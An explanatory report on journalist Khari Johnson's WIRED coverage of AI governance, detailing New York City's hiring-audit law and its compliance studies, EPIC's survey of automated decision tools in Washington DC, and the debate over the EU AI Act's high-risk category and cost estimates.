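# Khari Johnson's WIRED coverage of algorithmic harms, generative AI and AI governance

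## Who Khari Johnson is and what he covered at WIRED

Khari Johnson is an American journalist who has reported on artificial intelligence since 2016. He was a senior writer at WIRED from about 2021 to 2023. He wrote about policing there. He also covered software that screens job applicants or runs public services, chatbots released just before and after ChatGPT, and early attempts to audit and regulate such systems.

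In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain hiring and promotion tools, and the European Commission proposed the law that became the EU AI Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reporters covering AI policy at the time mostly wrote about rules that lawmakers were still drafting or that nobody had yet tried to enforce.

The WIRED articles were not available, so this report lists their titles and dates but does not describe their arguments. The evidence on each subject comes from laws, official documents, studies and Johnson's statements outside the magazine.

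### From council agendas to artificial intelligence

Johnson grew up in San Diego and studied journalism at San Francisco State University, with a minor in political science, according to his author page at The Markup. The most detailed record of his early career comes from the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab at the University of Virginia, where he was a fellow in 2024–25. From 2010 to 2014 he was an editor at Patch, a chain of local news sites that AOL owned for most of that time. He covered Imperial Beach, a small coastal city near the Mexican border, where he assigned, edited and reported stories on crime, politics and breaking news. He also wrote a column, "Your Town", that explained city council agendas in plain English before each meeting.

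In 2014 he started Through the Cracks, a project on how journalists and documentary makers use crowdfunding to pay for independent work. A team of ten collected examples and good practice, and outlets including the *Columbia Journalism Review* and *Nieman Reports* cited or republished the results. He then moved to NewCo Shift, a business publication, where he helped develop its first editorial products, including a daily newsletter for startups. His subjects there included smart cities, the effect of Millennials on the workplace and companies "driven by purpose and profit", according to *Wired hires Johnson to cover artificial intelligence*, a notice on Talking Biz News, which follows business journalists.

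He joined VentureBeat, a technology business news site, in June 2016. The Virginia lab and TWIML's *Khari Johnson*, a guest profile from a machine learning podcast, both describe him as the first person VentureBeat hired to build its AI channel. The channel was a small reporting team, and Johnson wrote its regular column, AI Weekly. He covered technical work in natural language processing and computer vision as well as ethics and policy. In January 2020, for example, nearly three years before ChatGPT popularized the technology, he wrote about Meena, an experimental Google chatbot. Google later renamed it LaMDA, and it became famous in 2022 when a Google engineer declared it sentient.

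WIRED hired him from VentureBeat to cover artificial intelligence. His work at the magazine went beyond AI harms, and sometimes beyond AI. The Virginia lab mentions stories on space law and on a plan that involved melting the Moon to get to Mars. McGill University's *Khari Johnson on AI and Journalism (Virtual Event)*, an announcement for a talk he gave after leaving, describes his WIRED beat as the "positive and negative ways AI shapes human lives".

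Johnson left WIRED to become the first technology reporter at CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics and policy (Talking Biz News, *CalMatters hires Johnson as its first tech reporter*). He now works at The Markup, a newsroom known for investigating technology companies and now part of CalMatters. His later stories focus on public services and people with little say over the technology in their lives. One CalMatters story, which appears on the *Khari Johnson* page of NSPR, a public radio station in Northern California, covered the end of a federal internet subsidy that affected three million Californians. Another, on The Markup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, covered an assessment by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, which concluded that children should avoid AI companion bots and that the law should enforce this.

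### His own account of the change

Johnson has briefly explained the turn in his reporting more than once, most fully on his author page at his current employer, CalMatters' *Khari Johnson*. He writes that he first covered AI as consumer technology, in stories "driven by products and profit". Then "human rights abuses and extreme power imbalances" gradually turned his attention to how technology affects society and the public interest. He says covering AI also taught him about antitrust, privacy and why policy matters. He now aims to tell the stories of people harmed by AI and to demand accountability, and he asks readers who know such a person to contact him.

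The page is in the third person, but Johnson very likely supplied the text himself, since nearly the same words appear on the *Khari Johnson* page of the Pulitzer Center, a foundation that funds journalism. The Karsh Institute of Democracy's *Khari Johnson* profile describes the change in his coverage a little more specifically, from consumer technology and startup funding rounds to "AI policy solutions to protect human rights" and the use of AI in policing, schools and health care.

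Johnson's account of what changed his mind is plausible but short on detail. He describes the kind of thing that moved him without naming a particular case, a person he interviewed, or a year.

Other records suggest that Johnson's focus changed before he joined WIRED. According to Talking Biz News, he was already covering "the intersection of ethics and policy" at VentureBeat when the magazine hired him. McGill University describes his VentureBeat stories as being about power and policy as well as notable uses of AI by businesses and governments. His interests probably shifted over about five years at VentureBeat and were mostly in place by the time he arrived at WIRED.

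Johnson's own account begins in 2016, with AI, and by that measure products and profit came first. But the story could also start earlier, because before 2016 he had spent four years reporting on a city government for the people who lived under it. A column that explains a council agenda before the vote resembles an article that explains how a public agency uses software to sort applicants, since both cover official decisions that residents would struggle to see in time to object. Seen this way, the years of covering funding rounds seem more like a detour than a beginning. Johnson does not make that connection in any of these profiles, though, and it may be too neat.

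Johnson has stated aims rather than policy positions. A reporter can want accountability for people harmed by AI and still doubt that a given audit law will deliver it. He comes closest to a general view on governance in the phrase about policy solutions, which presupposes that policy can protect human rights at least some of the time. In the profiles, he does not commit to a ban, a licensing scheme or a particular bill.

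Johnson has made many recorded appearances, but most of the published summaries reveal little of what he said. The Digital Technology for Democracy Lab lists conversations with NPR and MSNBC, an appearance on stage at WIRED's thirtieth anniversary and a talk at Howard University's Democracy Summit. It describes the theme as how people can "defend themselves and their communities from AI", a stronger phrase than anything on his CalMatters page because it presents AI as something people need to defend against. McGill's announcement introduces him but doesn't describe his talk. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, introduced an interview with him as an explanation of how California's attempts to regulate AI were going. On 27 February 2026, he was on a Knight Science Journalism Program panel at MIT about AI, journalism and democracy. The program's written report gives his focus as the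 effect of AI policy on human rights and the use of AI in policing, schools and government, but it quotes only the moderator's remarks from the panel.

### The articles, and how much they reveal

Records outside the magazine confirm the title, date and byline of two WIRED articles on these subjects:

- Johnson (2022), *LaMDA and the Sentient AI Trap*, 14 June 2022
- Johnson (2023), *Now that chat GPT is plugged in, things could get weird*, 28 March 2023

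Johnson probably wrote four other articles on the same subjects, but the independent evidence is weaker. The American Council on Science and Health's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary that starts from *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (September 2021), gives the article's title and magazine but no author. The University of Michigan School of Information's *When it comes to AI, companies will "push for profit over rights"* linked to *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger* as a new WIRED story on 17 February 2023, also without naming the writer. For *The Movement to Hold AI Accountable Gains More Steam* (December 2021) and *Algorithms Quietly Run the City of DC—and Maybe Your Hometown* (November 2022), the attribution to Johnson is likely but unconfirmed.

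These subjects fit what Johnson says about himself. Two of the six titles are about how governments should define or police AI, one is about a city's use of algorithms on its residents, and none is about a funding round. Four of the articles came out before ChatGPT, so his interest in these questions was not a response to the rush of attention that followed its release.

Titles are poor evidence of a reporter's opinions, because editors usually write the headlines and assign or approve the stories. A magazine that hires someone to cover AI in 2021 will want articles about the EU's proposed law whatever that person thinks of it. These six articles were also selected for their bearing on governance and language models, so they cannot show how much of his work covered those subjects. His choice of subjects is consistent with his stated aims, but it would also be consistent with a competent reporter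 on a busy beat who held no strong views. His own profiles are the main reason to think those aims influenced his choices.

Journalists who look for people harmed by technology will find them, but the cases they collect show that a harm happens, and often how, without showing how common it is. In Johnson's defence, a fair sample is often impossible to get, because many people never learn that software played a part in a decision about them. How much weight a single case deserves therefore depends on whether anyone has tested the system involved and how many people the test covered.

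### Two kinds of software

Most of the systems in these articles are one of two kinds. The first is the **large language model**, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models.

The basic operation is simple to describe. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer version. A paragraph is the result of doing this a hundred times or so. In symbols, the probability of a whole sequence of words is a product of one-step predictions:

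P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Training consists of showing the model real text with the next word hidden, checking how much probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this probability rises. "Large" refers both to the amount of text and to the number of parameters. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million of them; the largest version of LaMDA, four years later, had 137 billion. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, to make it useful in conversation.

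Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2024), says some wrong answers from language models are inevitable because the models "are not information retrieval systems—they're 'what word comes next?' systems". Fiesler was commenting on a chatbot that had claimed to be a parent on social media, and thought the developers should have anticipated this. The model had learned which words are likely to appear, and "as a parent" is a likely way to begin a sentence in an online discussion among parents. Fiesler would keep chatbots out of conversations that ought to be between people, and away from legal, medical or business advice.

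The contrast with retrieval doesn't always hold, because developers can connect a language model to a search engine or a database, as Google did with LaMDA, and the answers then draw on documents that the program has looked up. The phrase "what word comes next?" also doesn't imply a limit on ability, since predicting the next line of a correct proof may take a good deal of mathematics. Fiesler's description does explain why fluent writing can be false.

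An **automated decision system** is software that makes, or substantially informs, a decision about a person. The definition depends on the software's purpose, and the technology can be quite primitive. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, includes anything that analyses data "to aid or replace human decision-making", from a simple scoresheet to machine learning.

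Suppose a city office uses a program to score applications for housing aid, with points for income, family size and past evictions. If every applicant above 60 points automatically gets a place on the list, the software has replaced the official. If the official sees the score and then decides, the software has only informed the decision, but how much it matters depends on the official's habits. An official who reads every file may overrule the score often, while one with two hundred files to clear in an afternoon will mostly approve whatever the program recommends, which makes the human review close to a formality. This is why the word "substantially" matters so much in the definition, and why an organisation that wants to avoid regulation has a motive to insist that a person always decides.

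With machine learning, a program sets the points instead of an official, by finding features associated with decisions or outcomes in past cases. If earlier officials treated one group worse, the program can learn to do the same, even with the group's name removed from the data, because a postcode or a gap in employment may indicate who belongs to it.

The two categories overlap. A chatbot that drafts a birthday message makes no decision about anyone, but an employer who asks the same chatbot to rank fifty job applications makes it part of an automated decision system. A user can read the chatbot's answer and judge it, but an applicant may see only a rejection and not know that software was involved. Public agencies can be just as opaque as employers. EPIC worked for fourteen months, using interviews, legal research and freedom of information requests, to list 29 automated tools in use by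 the government of Washington, DC.

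## Hiring software in New York and automated decisions in Washington, DC

Johnson wants accountability for people harmed by AI. That requires knowing where the software is used and how it affects people. New York City passed a law to make employers publish that information. In Washington, DC, a research group had to get it from public agencies one request at a time.

### What Local Law 144 requires

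The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 on 10 November 2021. It became law in December without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature or veto, according to the certificate in New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was still writing the detailed rules and did not begin enforcement until 5 July 2023.

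The law in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment about whom to hire or promote. An employer may screen people with such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and of the characteristics it will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

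*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains whom the law covers. The job must be at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Employment agencies in the city are also covered. The law applies to screening at any stage, even if a manager makes the final choice. It doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because they haven't applied yet. The companies that build the tools don't have to audit them.

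*NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), in AGORA, defines "substantially" to cover an employer that relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. For example, a company needs an audit if it gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each. If it instead gave the interview 40% and the score 30%, it would not need one, provided it never let the score overrule the other criteria.

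### Working out an impact ratio

The central calculation in a bias audit is short. If 30 of 100 applicants in one group advance, and 50 of 100 in another, the selection rates are 30% and 50%. The first group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the higher one:

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Falling below 0.8 does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, but a ratio of 0.6 would worry most employment lawyers.

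Neither Local Law 144 nor its rules set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, because the law requires no particular action after a bad result, according to the department's guidance. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate.

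### The arguments before it passed

The bill began as a regulation on the sale of hiring tools. In Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), a letter to the bill's sponsor, Laurie Cumbo, twelve civil rights, labour and community groups said they could not support it as drafted. They argued that a test before the sale cannot show how a tool treats applicants for a particular job, because only the employer has that data. They also objected that vendors could audit themselves and that nobody would pay a penalty for selling or using a biased tool. They feared that even a well-written law would be "little more than a dead letter" unless applicants had a right to sue. Albert Fox Cahn, the project's director, told the council that the bill would be a "rubber stamp", according to CBS News' *New York City wants to restrict artificial intelligence in hiring*.

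Other critics doubted that audits could adequately detect bias. Manish Raghavan, a Cornell researcher who studied hiring algorithms, called the bill a step in the right direction but warned that equal selection rates can hide differences in how accurately a tool judges each group (Raghavan (2020), in *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*). A tool might recommend half the white applicants and half the Black applicants, yet identify the strongest candidates well only among the white applicants. Strong Black candidates would then lose out even though the impact ratio was 1. Raghavan called this differential validity and wanted audits to report it. He also noted that auditors cannot test for bias based on traits that nobody records, such as sexual orientation.

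Disability raises the same difficulty. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), twenty groups asked the council to protect disabled applicants. By April 2021, a coalition that included EPIC, the group behind the Washington investigation, wanted a moratorium on hiring tools instead of audits. The signers wrote in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020* that there was "no consensus on what an effective bias audit would look like".

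Supporters mostly argued for transparency. Athena Karp, who ran the hiring platform HiredScore, told the council that candidates should know how employers use these tools. She also argued that people reading résumés "can't un-see" details that bias them, such as a shared university. Cumbo's office told critics that the bill was at an early stage and would change. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist, strongly supported the bill in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020). But she wanted audits to check whether a tool works, meaning whether it picks good candidates any better than a coin flip.

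The council changed the bill. The final version puts the duty on employers who use a tool and requires an independent auditor. It preserves any right to sue that applicants already had but creates no new one, and it leaves out disability and age.

The vote was 38 to 4. In *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*, O'Brien (2021) found little vocal opposition from vendors. Pymetrics, which sold game-like job assessments and already published fairness audits, had lobbied for the bill. HireVue, a video interview company, welcomed it, and the Greater New York Chamber of Commerce did not expect employers to find it a burden. Stoyanovich still liked the notices to applicants but now thought the audit requirements "very easy to meet". Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the audits could become a "fig leaf" for risky products.

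Cahn and his colleague Evan Enzer urged a veto in Gotham Gazette's *Mayor Must Veto Bill Passed by City Council*. They wrote that requiring algorithm audits in 2021 was like requiring financial audits before modern accounting rules existed. One could answer that a profession develops its rules through practice, so some audits have to come before the rules.

### 391 employers, 18 audits

The first large attempt to find the audits, Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), began less than four months after enforcement started. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell students acting as job seekers searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Because the students did not apply for jobs, they could not see notices that employers send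 only to applicants.

They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

The researchers found no posted audit for about 95% of employers, but the study can't show how many of them were breaking the law. Some might not use such hiring software, or might give its score too little weight for the law to apply. Others might have posted an audit on a page the researchers couldn't find, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so they can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York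 jobs.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, which may make the tools look better than they are. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that line, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyer could have sound reasons to advise against posting. The researchers estimate that the fine for withholding an audit is at most $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case built on a published ratio could cost far more.

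### Inside the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours on employers' and auditors' websites, copied the results into one dataset and checked each entry by hand. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, so the old results were no longer available unless someone had saved them.

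In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which reported the share of ratios that were low, not the share of audits containing one. Each audit contains many ratios, for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over a large share of audits. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

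In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the ratio divides each group's rate by the highest one. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. These findings largely support Cahn and Enzer's remark about accounting rules.

The data had problems too. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the city lets employers pool these, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analysis. Another 16% of reports used test data. In one of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not be used to assess the tool.

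Missing information about applicants matters most. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the rules forbid auditors to guess. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing people could move each result. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

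s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

A group's selection rate is lowest if all the applicants of unknown sex belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. For example, if a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. If there are also 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

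By this method, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the missing numbers could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is more realistic, but it still means that many tools' clean results depend on which applicants chose not to fill in a form.

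### Who checks the employers

The department acts mainly on complaints. To complain, an applicant has to suspect that software screened the application, that the law covers that software and that no valid audit exists. The employer holds nearly all of that information.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm's summary mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of whether employers complied. The inaccurate reviews are more worrying, because they mean officials could examine an employer and still misjudge its compliance. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises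 Improvements*). DCI sells bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The law was still in force in August 2026, when Washington Legal Foundation (2026) compared it with newer state rules. As written, Illinois's human rights law goes further. Since 1 January 2026 it has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, while New York's audit law only requires employers to measure and publish the results.

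### From food benefits to a fraud score in Washington

In Washington, EPIC had no audit law to help it find the software that public agencies use on residents. Its *Screened & Scored in D.C.* lists 29 tools in schools, health care, housing, benefits and criminal justice. That total is a little high if the subject is decisions about people, because one entry is a set of interactive charts for planning schools and another scores companies that bid for government contracts. Other tools matter a great deal to individuals, such as the questionnaire scores that help caseworkers decide which homeless people get housing first.

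FraudCaster, one of these systems, came from Pondera Solutions, a company owned by Thomson Reuters. In May 2020 Pondera offered it, along with the investigation-management software CaseTracker, to the District's Department of Human Services for SNAP, the federal programme once called food stamps. The offer, Pondera Solutions' *Pondera CaseTracker and FraudCaster* (2020), included incentives for ordering by 15 June.

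FraudCaster combines the agency's records on people who receive benefits with outside data, which EPIC traces to data brokers, credit reporting agencies, location services and social media, among other sources. It looks for patterns that supposedly indicate fraud and gives each person a risk score. EPIC (2021) learned from the agency's documents that travelling long distances can raise the score. Pondera says agencies use the score to decide where to send their investigators. If so, a high score leads to an investigation, and a person decides what happens to the benefits.

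The reasonable case for such a tool is that an agency with few investigators needs some way to choose whom to investigate, and tips from neighbours may be worse than a score. But people also travel a long way to shop because the nearest supermarket is expensive or because they are staying with family. Whether the score is better than the alternatives depends on its error rates.

When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate tool can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 recipients commit fraud, and a tool catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It flags 800 people who committed fraud and 4,950 who did not, so about six of every seven people it flags are innocent. These numbers are invented, because EPIC's list of the records it obtained contains no study from which to calculate the real ones.

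### What the records left out

Through records requests, EPIC got Pondera's proposal and contract, and later a technical manual, Pondera Solutions' *FraudCaster Master Design Document* (2022), whose pages are marked proprietary and confidential. These documents show what the District bought. None of the benefits or housing records on EPIC's list is a validation study, meaning a test of whether the scores predict what they are supposed to predict. The list does include a 2019 validation study of the tool that scores criminal defendants before trial. Pondera may have a study of FraudCaster that it never gave the agency, or nobody may have done one.

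The D.C. Housing Authority used RentGrow to screen applicants, partly by predicting who would fail to pay rent on time. EPIC (2021) asked the authority for any studies of the screening's accuracy and received contracts, letters and procedures. EPIC (2024) asked again for validation studies, and also for RentGrow's procedure for correcting mistakes in an applicant's report. In October 2024, the National Association of Consumer Advocates sued RentGrow over its tenant screening in the District (*Complaint*, 2024). RentGrow (2025) admitted in its reply that it had contracted with the Housing Authority, which EPIC had known since the authority released the contracts in 2021.

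Four agencies, including the public schools and the child welfare agency, had not answered EPIC's requests when it published its findings online. EPIC blames weak transparency laws, opaque purchasing, the power of vendors and the decline of local journalism.

The District's attorney general had proposed a legal remedy in December 2021. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* reports that the draft would have made businesses audit their algorithms for bias in employment, education, finance and other areas. EPIC testified in favour of the resulting bill, the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, in 2022. Brookings describes the draft as aimed at businesses, so it might have helped job applicants more than people scored by a city agency.

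### Disclosure by law and discovery by request

Researchers in New York have impact ratios for 116 audits but cannot tell which employers use hiring software but publish nothing. In Washington, EPIC can name the agencies and vendors, but it mostly cannot say how accurate the tools are or whether they treat groups differently. New York's method is the only practical one for private employers, since freedom of information laws do not give outsiders access to a company's files. It also takes less effort from the public, though six people still had to spend hundreds of hours finding the published documents.

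Both cities depend heavily on what the software's users choose to reveal. New York requires its agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year, and a similar list in Washington would have saved EPIC months of work. But City & State (2026) reports that a state audit that year criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools.

Wright and colleagues would remove much of that discretion by having the hiring law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a single public collection of audits. With both changes, a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a violation, although an inspector would still have to find out whether the employer uses such software.

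## Early AI regulation in the European Union and the United States

New York requires employers to audit their hiring tools but places no requirements on the companies that build them. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed that builders instead do most of the compliance work, before the first sale. The EU adopted a revised version, the AI Act, in 2024, but its main rules for hiring software will not apply until December 2027. Over the same years, politicians in Washington produced a bill, a set of principles and an executive order, none of which is binding in late 2026.

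### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use. According to the Library of Congress's *European Union* (2021), the Commission wanted to ban harmful subliminal manipulation, systems that exploit people's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Police could still have used live identification in a few situations, usually with prior authorisation.

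High-risk AI would stay legal but face the strictest requirements. Transparency rules would require telling people when they were dealing with chatbots, deepfakes or software that claims to detect emotions. Most AI would face no new requirements. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) gives spam filters and video games as examples.

Fines would be up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for a banned use, and up to €20 million or 4% for most other violations.

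### How a résumé-ranking tool becomes high-risk

The proposal applied only to software that counted as AI, which it defined as software built with machine learning, statistics, or "logic- and knowledge-based" methods. Software sold to rank job applicants by their résumés clearly qualified if it had learned from past hiring decisions. It might also have qualified if it used only hand-written rules, such as ten points for a degree.

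Under the EU's proposed regulation, an AI system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use was listed in Annex III. The list included recruitment software for "screening or filtering applications", as quoted in Regulating for Globalization's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021). The maker's stated purpose determined whether a system was high-risk, and officials would look for that purpose in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

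Nobody would have to show that the tool was biased or inaccurate. Unlike under Local Law 144, the weight an employer gave the score wouldn't matter either.

Before selling the tool, its maker would have to:

- use training data that is relevant, representative and checked for errors;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give employers clear instructions, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it;
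- make it accurate, robust and secure;
- set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product;
- assess whether the tool meets all these requirements, and register it in a public EU database.

After the sale, the maker would have to monitor the tool, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment after any substantial change. The public database would have improved on New York's law. But the maker of a résumé tool would carry out the assessment itself, with no independent auditor.

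### Too wide or too narrow

The argument over the "high-risk" category began before the proposal. For their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) read 408 position papers that companies, public bodies and campaigners had sent the Commission in 2020. The definition of "high-risk" was the most important point in many of them. At least 74 described it as unclear or in need of work, and they differed on whether it was too broad or too narrow. Costs came up less than later headlines would suggest, and as many as 84% of the papers did not explicitly raise them.

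WIRED published *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* in September 2021, during the next round of debate. Most business groups accepted some regulation but disputed its reach. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association, called the focus on high-risk cases appropriate but wanted a more precise scope. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) objected to "pre-judging products as high-risk". Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that the Act defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. They wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank.

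Trade unions thought the proposal did too little. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complained in *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence* that the proposal "fails to address the workplace dimension". Regulating for Globalization, a labour law blog, agreed that AI at work belonged in the high-risk category but found the protection of workers far from sufficient. The digital rights network EDRi (2021) also asked for stronger protection of fundamental rights.

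Italy suggested limiting the definition of AI to machine learning and "self-running algorithms", in comments reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). It also worried that the word "software" would leave out chips with AI built into the hardware. By late 2021, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021), where national ministers negotiate laws, had rewritten the classification rules and added safety components of digital infrastructure to the list.

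A broad definition of AI matters less than Barczentewicz and Mueller suggested, because the heavy duties also depend on how a system is used. A formula that forecasts ice cream sales could count as AI and still carry no duties. The definition does matter for simple software in a listed area, such as a points system for job applicants. The unions had the better argument there, because an applicant wrongly rejected by a crude points system is no better off than one wrongly rejected by a neural network.

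### Where €31 billion came from

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), the opening of the full report, adds that these figures exclude effects that are harder to count, such as founders moving abroad.

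The raw numbers came from Renda and colleagues, whom the Commission had hired to estimate costs. They took an imaginary AI system worth €170,000 and priced each requirement per year: €2,763 for training data, €4,390 for documents and records, €3,627 for information to users, €7,764 for human oversight, and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. The total comes to 17% of the system's value:

€29,277 ÷ €170,000 ≈ 0.172

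The higher of their two forecasts for AI investment in the EU adds up to about €182 billion for 2021–25. Mueller almost certainly got the headline figure by multiplying that by 0.172, which gives €31.3 billion.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, published a rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS pointed out that Mueller had applied the cost to all AI, although the proposal put these duties only on high-risk systems. Mueller had also counted work that careful companies already do, such as checking that a product is accurate. The Commission's own estimate was lower still, partly because it left out some categories of cost the study had included.

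| Estimate | Share of AI covered | Work companies already do | Cost in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | All of it | Counted as a new cost | €31 billion, 2021–25 |
| Renda and colleagues, requirements only | 10% | Deducted, up to 36% by 2025 | About €2.4 billion, 2021–25 |
| Renda and colleagues, with conformity assessment | 10% | Deducted from the requirements | About €4.4 billion, 2021–25 |
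| European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) | 5–15% | Deducted | €100–500 million by 2025, plus checks worth 2–5% of high-risk investment |

The rows for Renda and colleagues use their higher market forecast and add up their yearly figures.

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the assumption that 10% of AI systems were high-risk was arbitrary, since sectors worth up to 35% of the European economy fell under the high-risk headings. CEPS replied that the list names particular uses, not whole sectors. A school's exam-scoring software would be high-risk, but its heating controls would not be on the education list. Even if 35% of AI systems were high-risk, the study's method would put the cost at roughly €15 billion, about half of Mueller's total. But Mueller was right that nobody knew the true share. Renda and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that the share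 would depend on the definition, so the dispute over cost was partly a dispute over what counted as high-risk.

The €400,000 figure has a better basis than the €31 billion one. It is the top of the study's range for a firm of 100 people that must build a quality management system from scratch. For a firm of 50, the study gives €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. That is still a lot of money for a small software company, and CEPS conceded that such costs were relevant for small firms. Part of that sum would pay for outside reviewers, whom the maker of a résumé tool would not need. Small Business Standards' *SBS position paper AI Act consultation* (2021) said that small companies could not absorb the cost of compliance. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, accused the Commission of underestimating the cost.

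In Tech Monitor, Mueller asked why a law was needed if good companies already test for accuracy. A Commission official replied that fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". The two positions are more compatible than either side allowed, because the proposal would add little cost for companies that were already careful. Most of the 17% would fall on careless companies, which is roughly what the law's supporters wanted.

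### What the EU adopted, and then postponed

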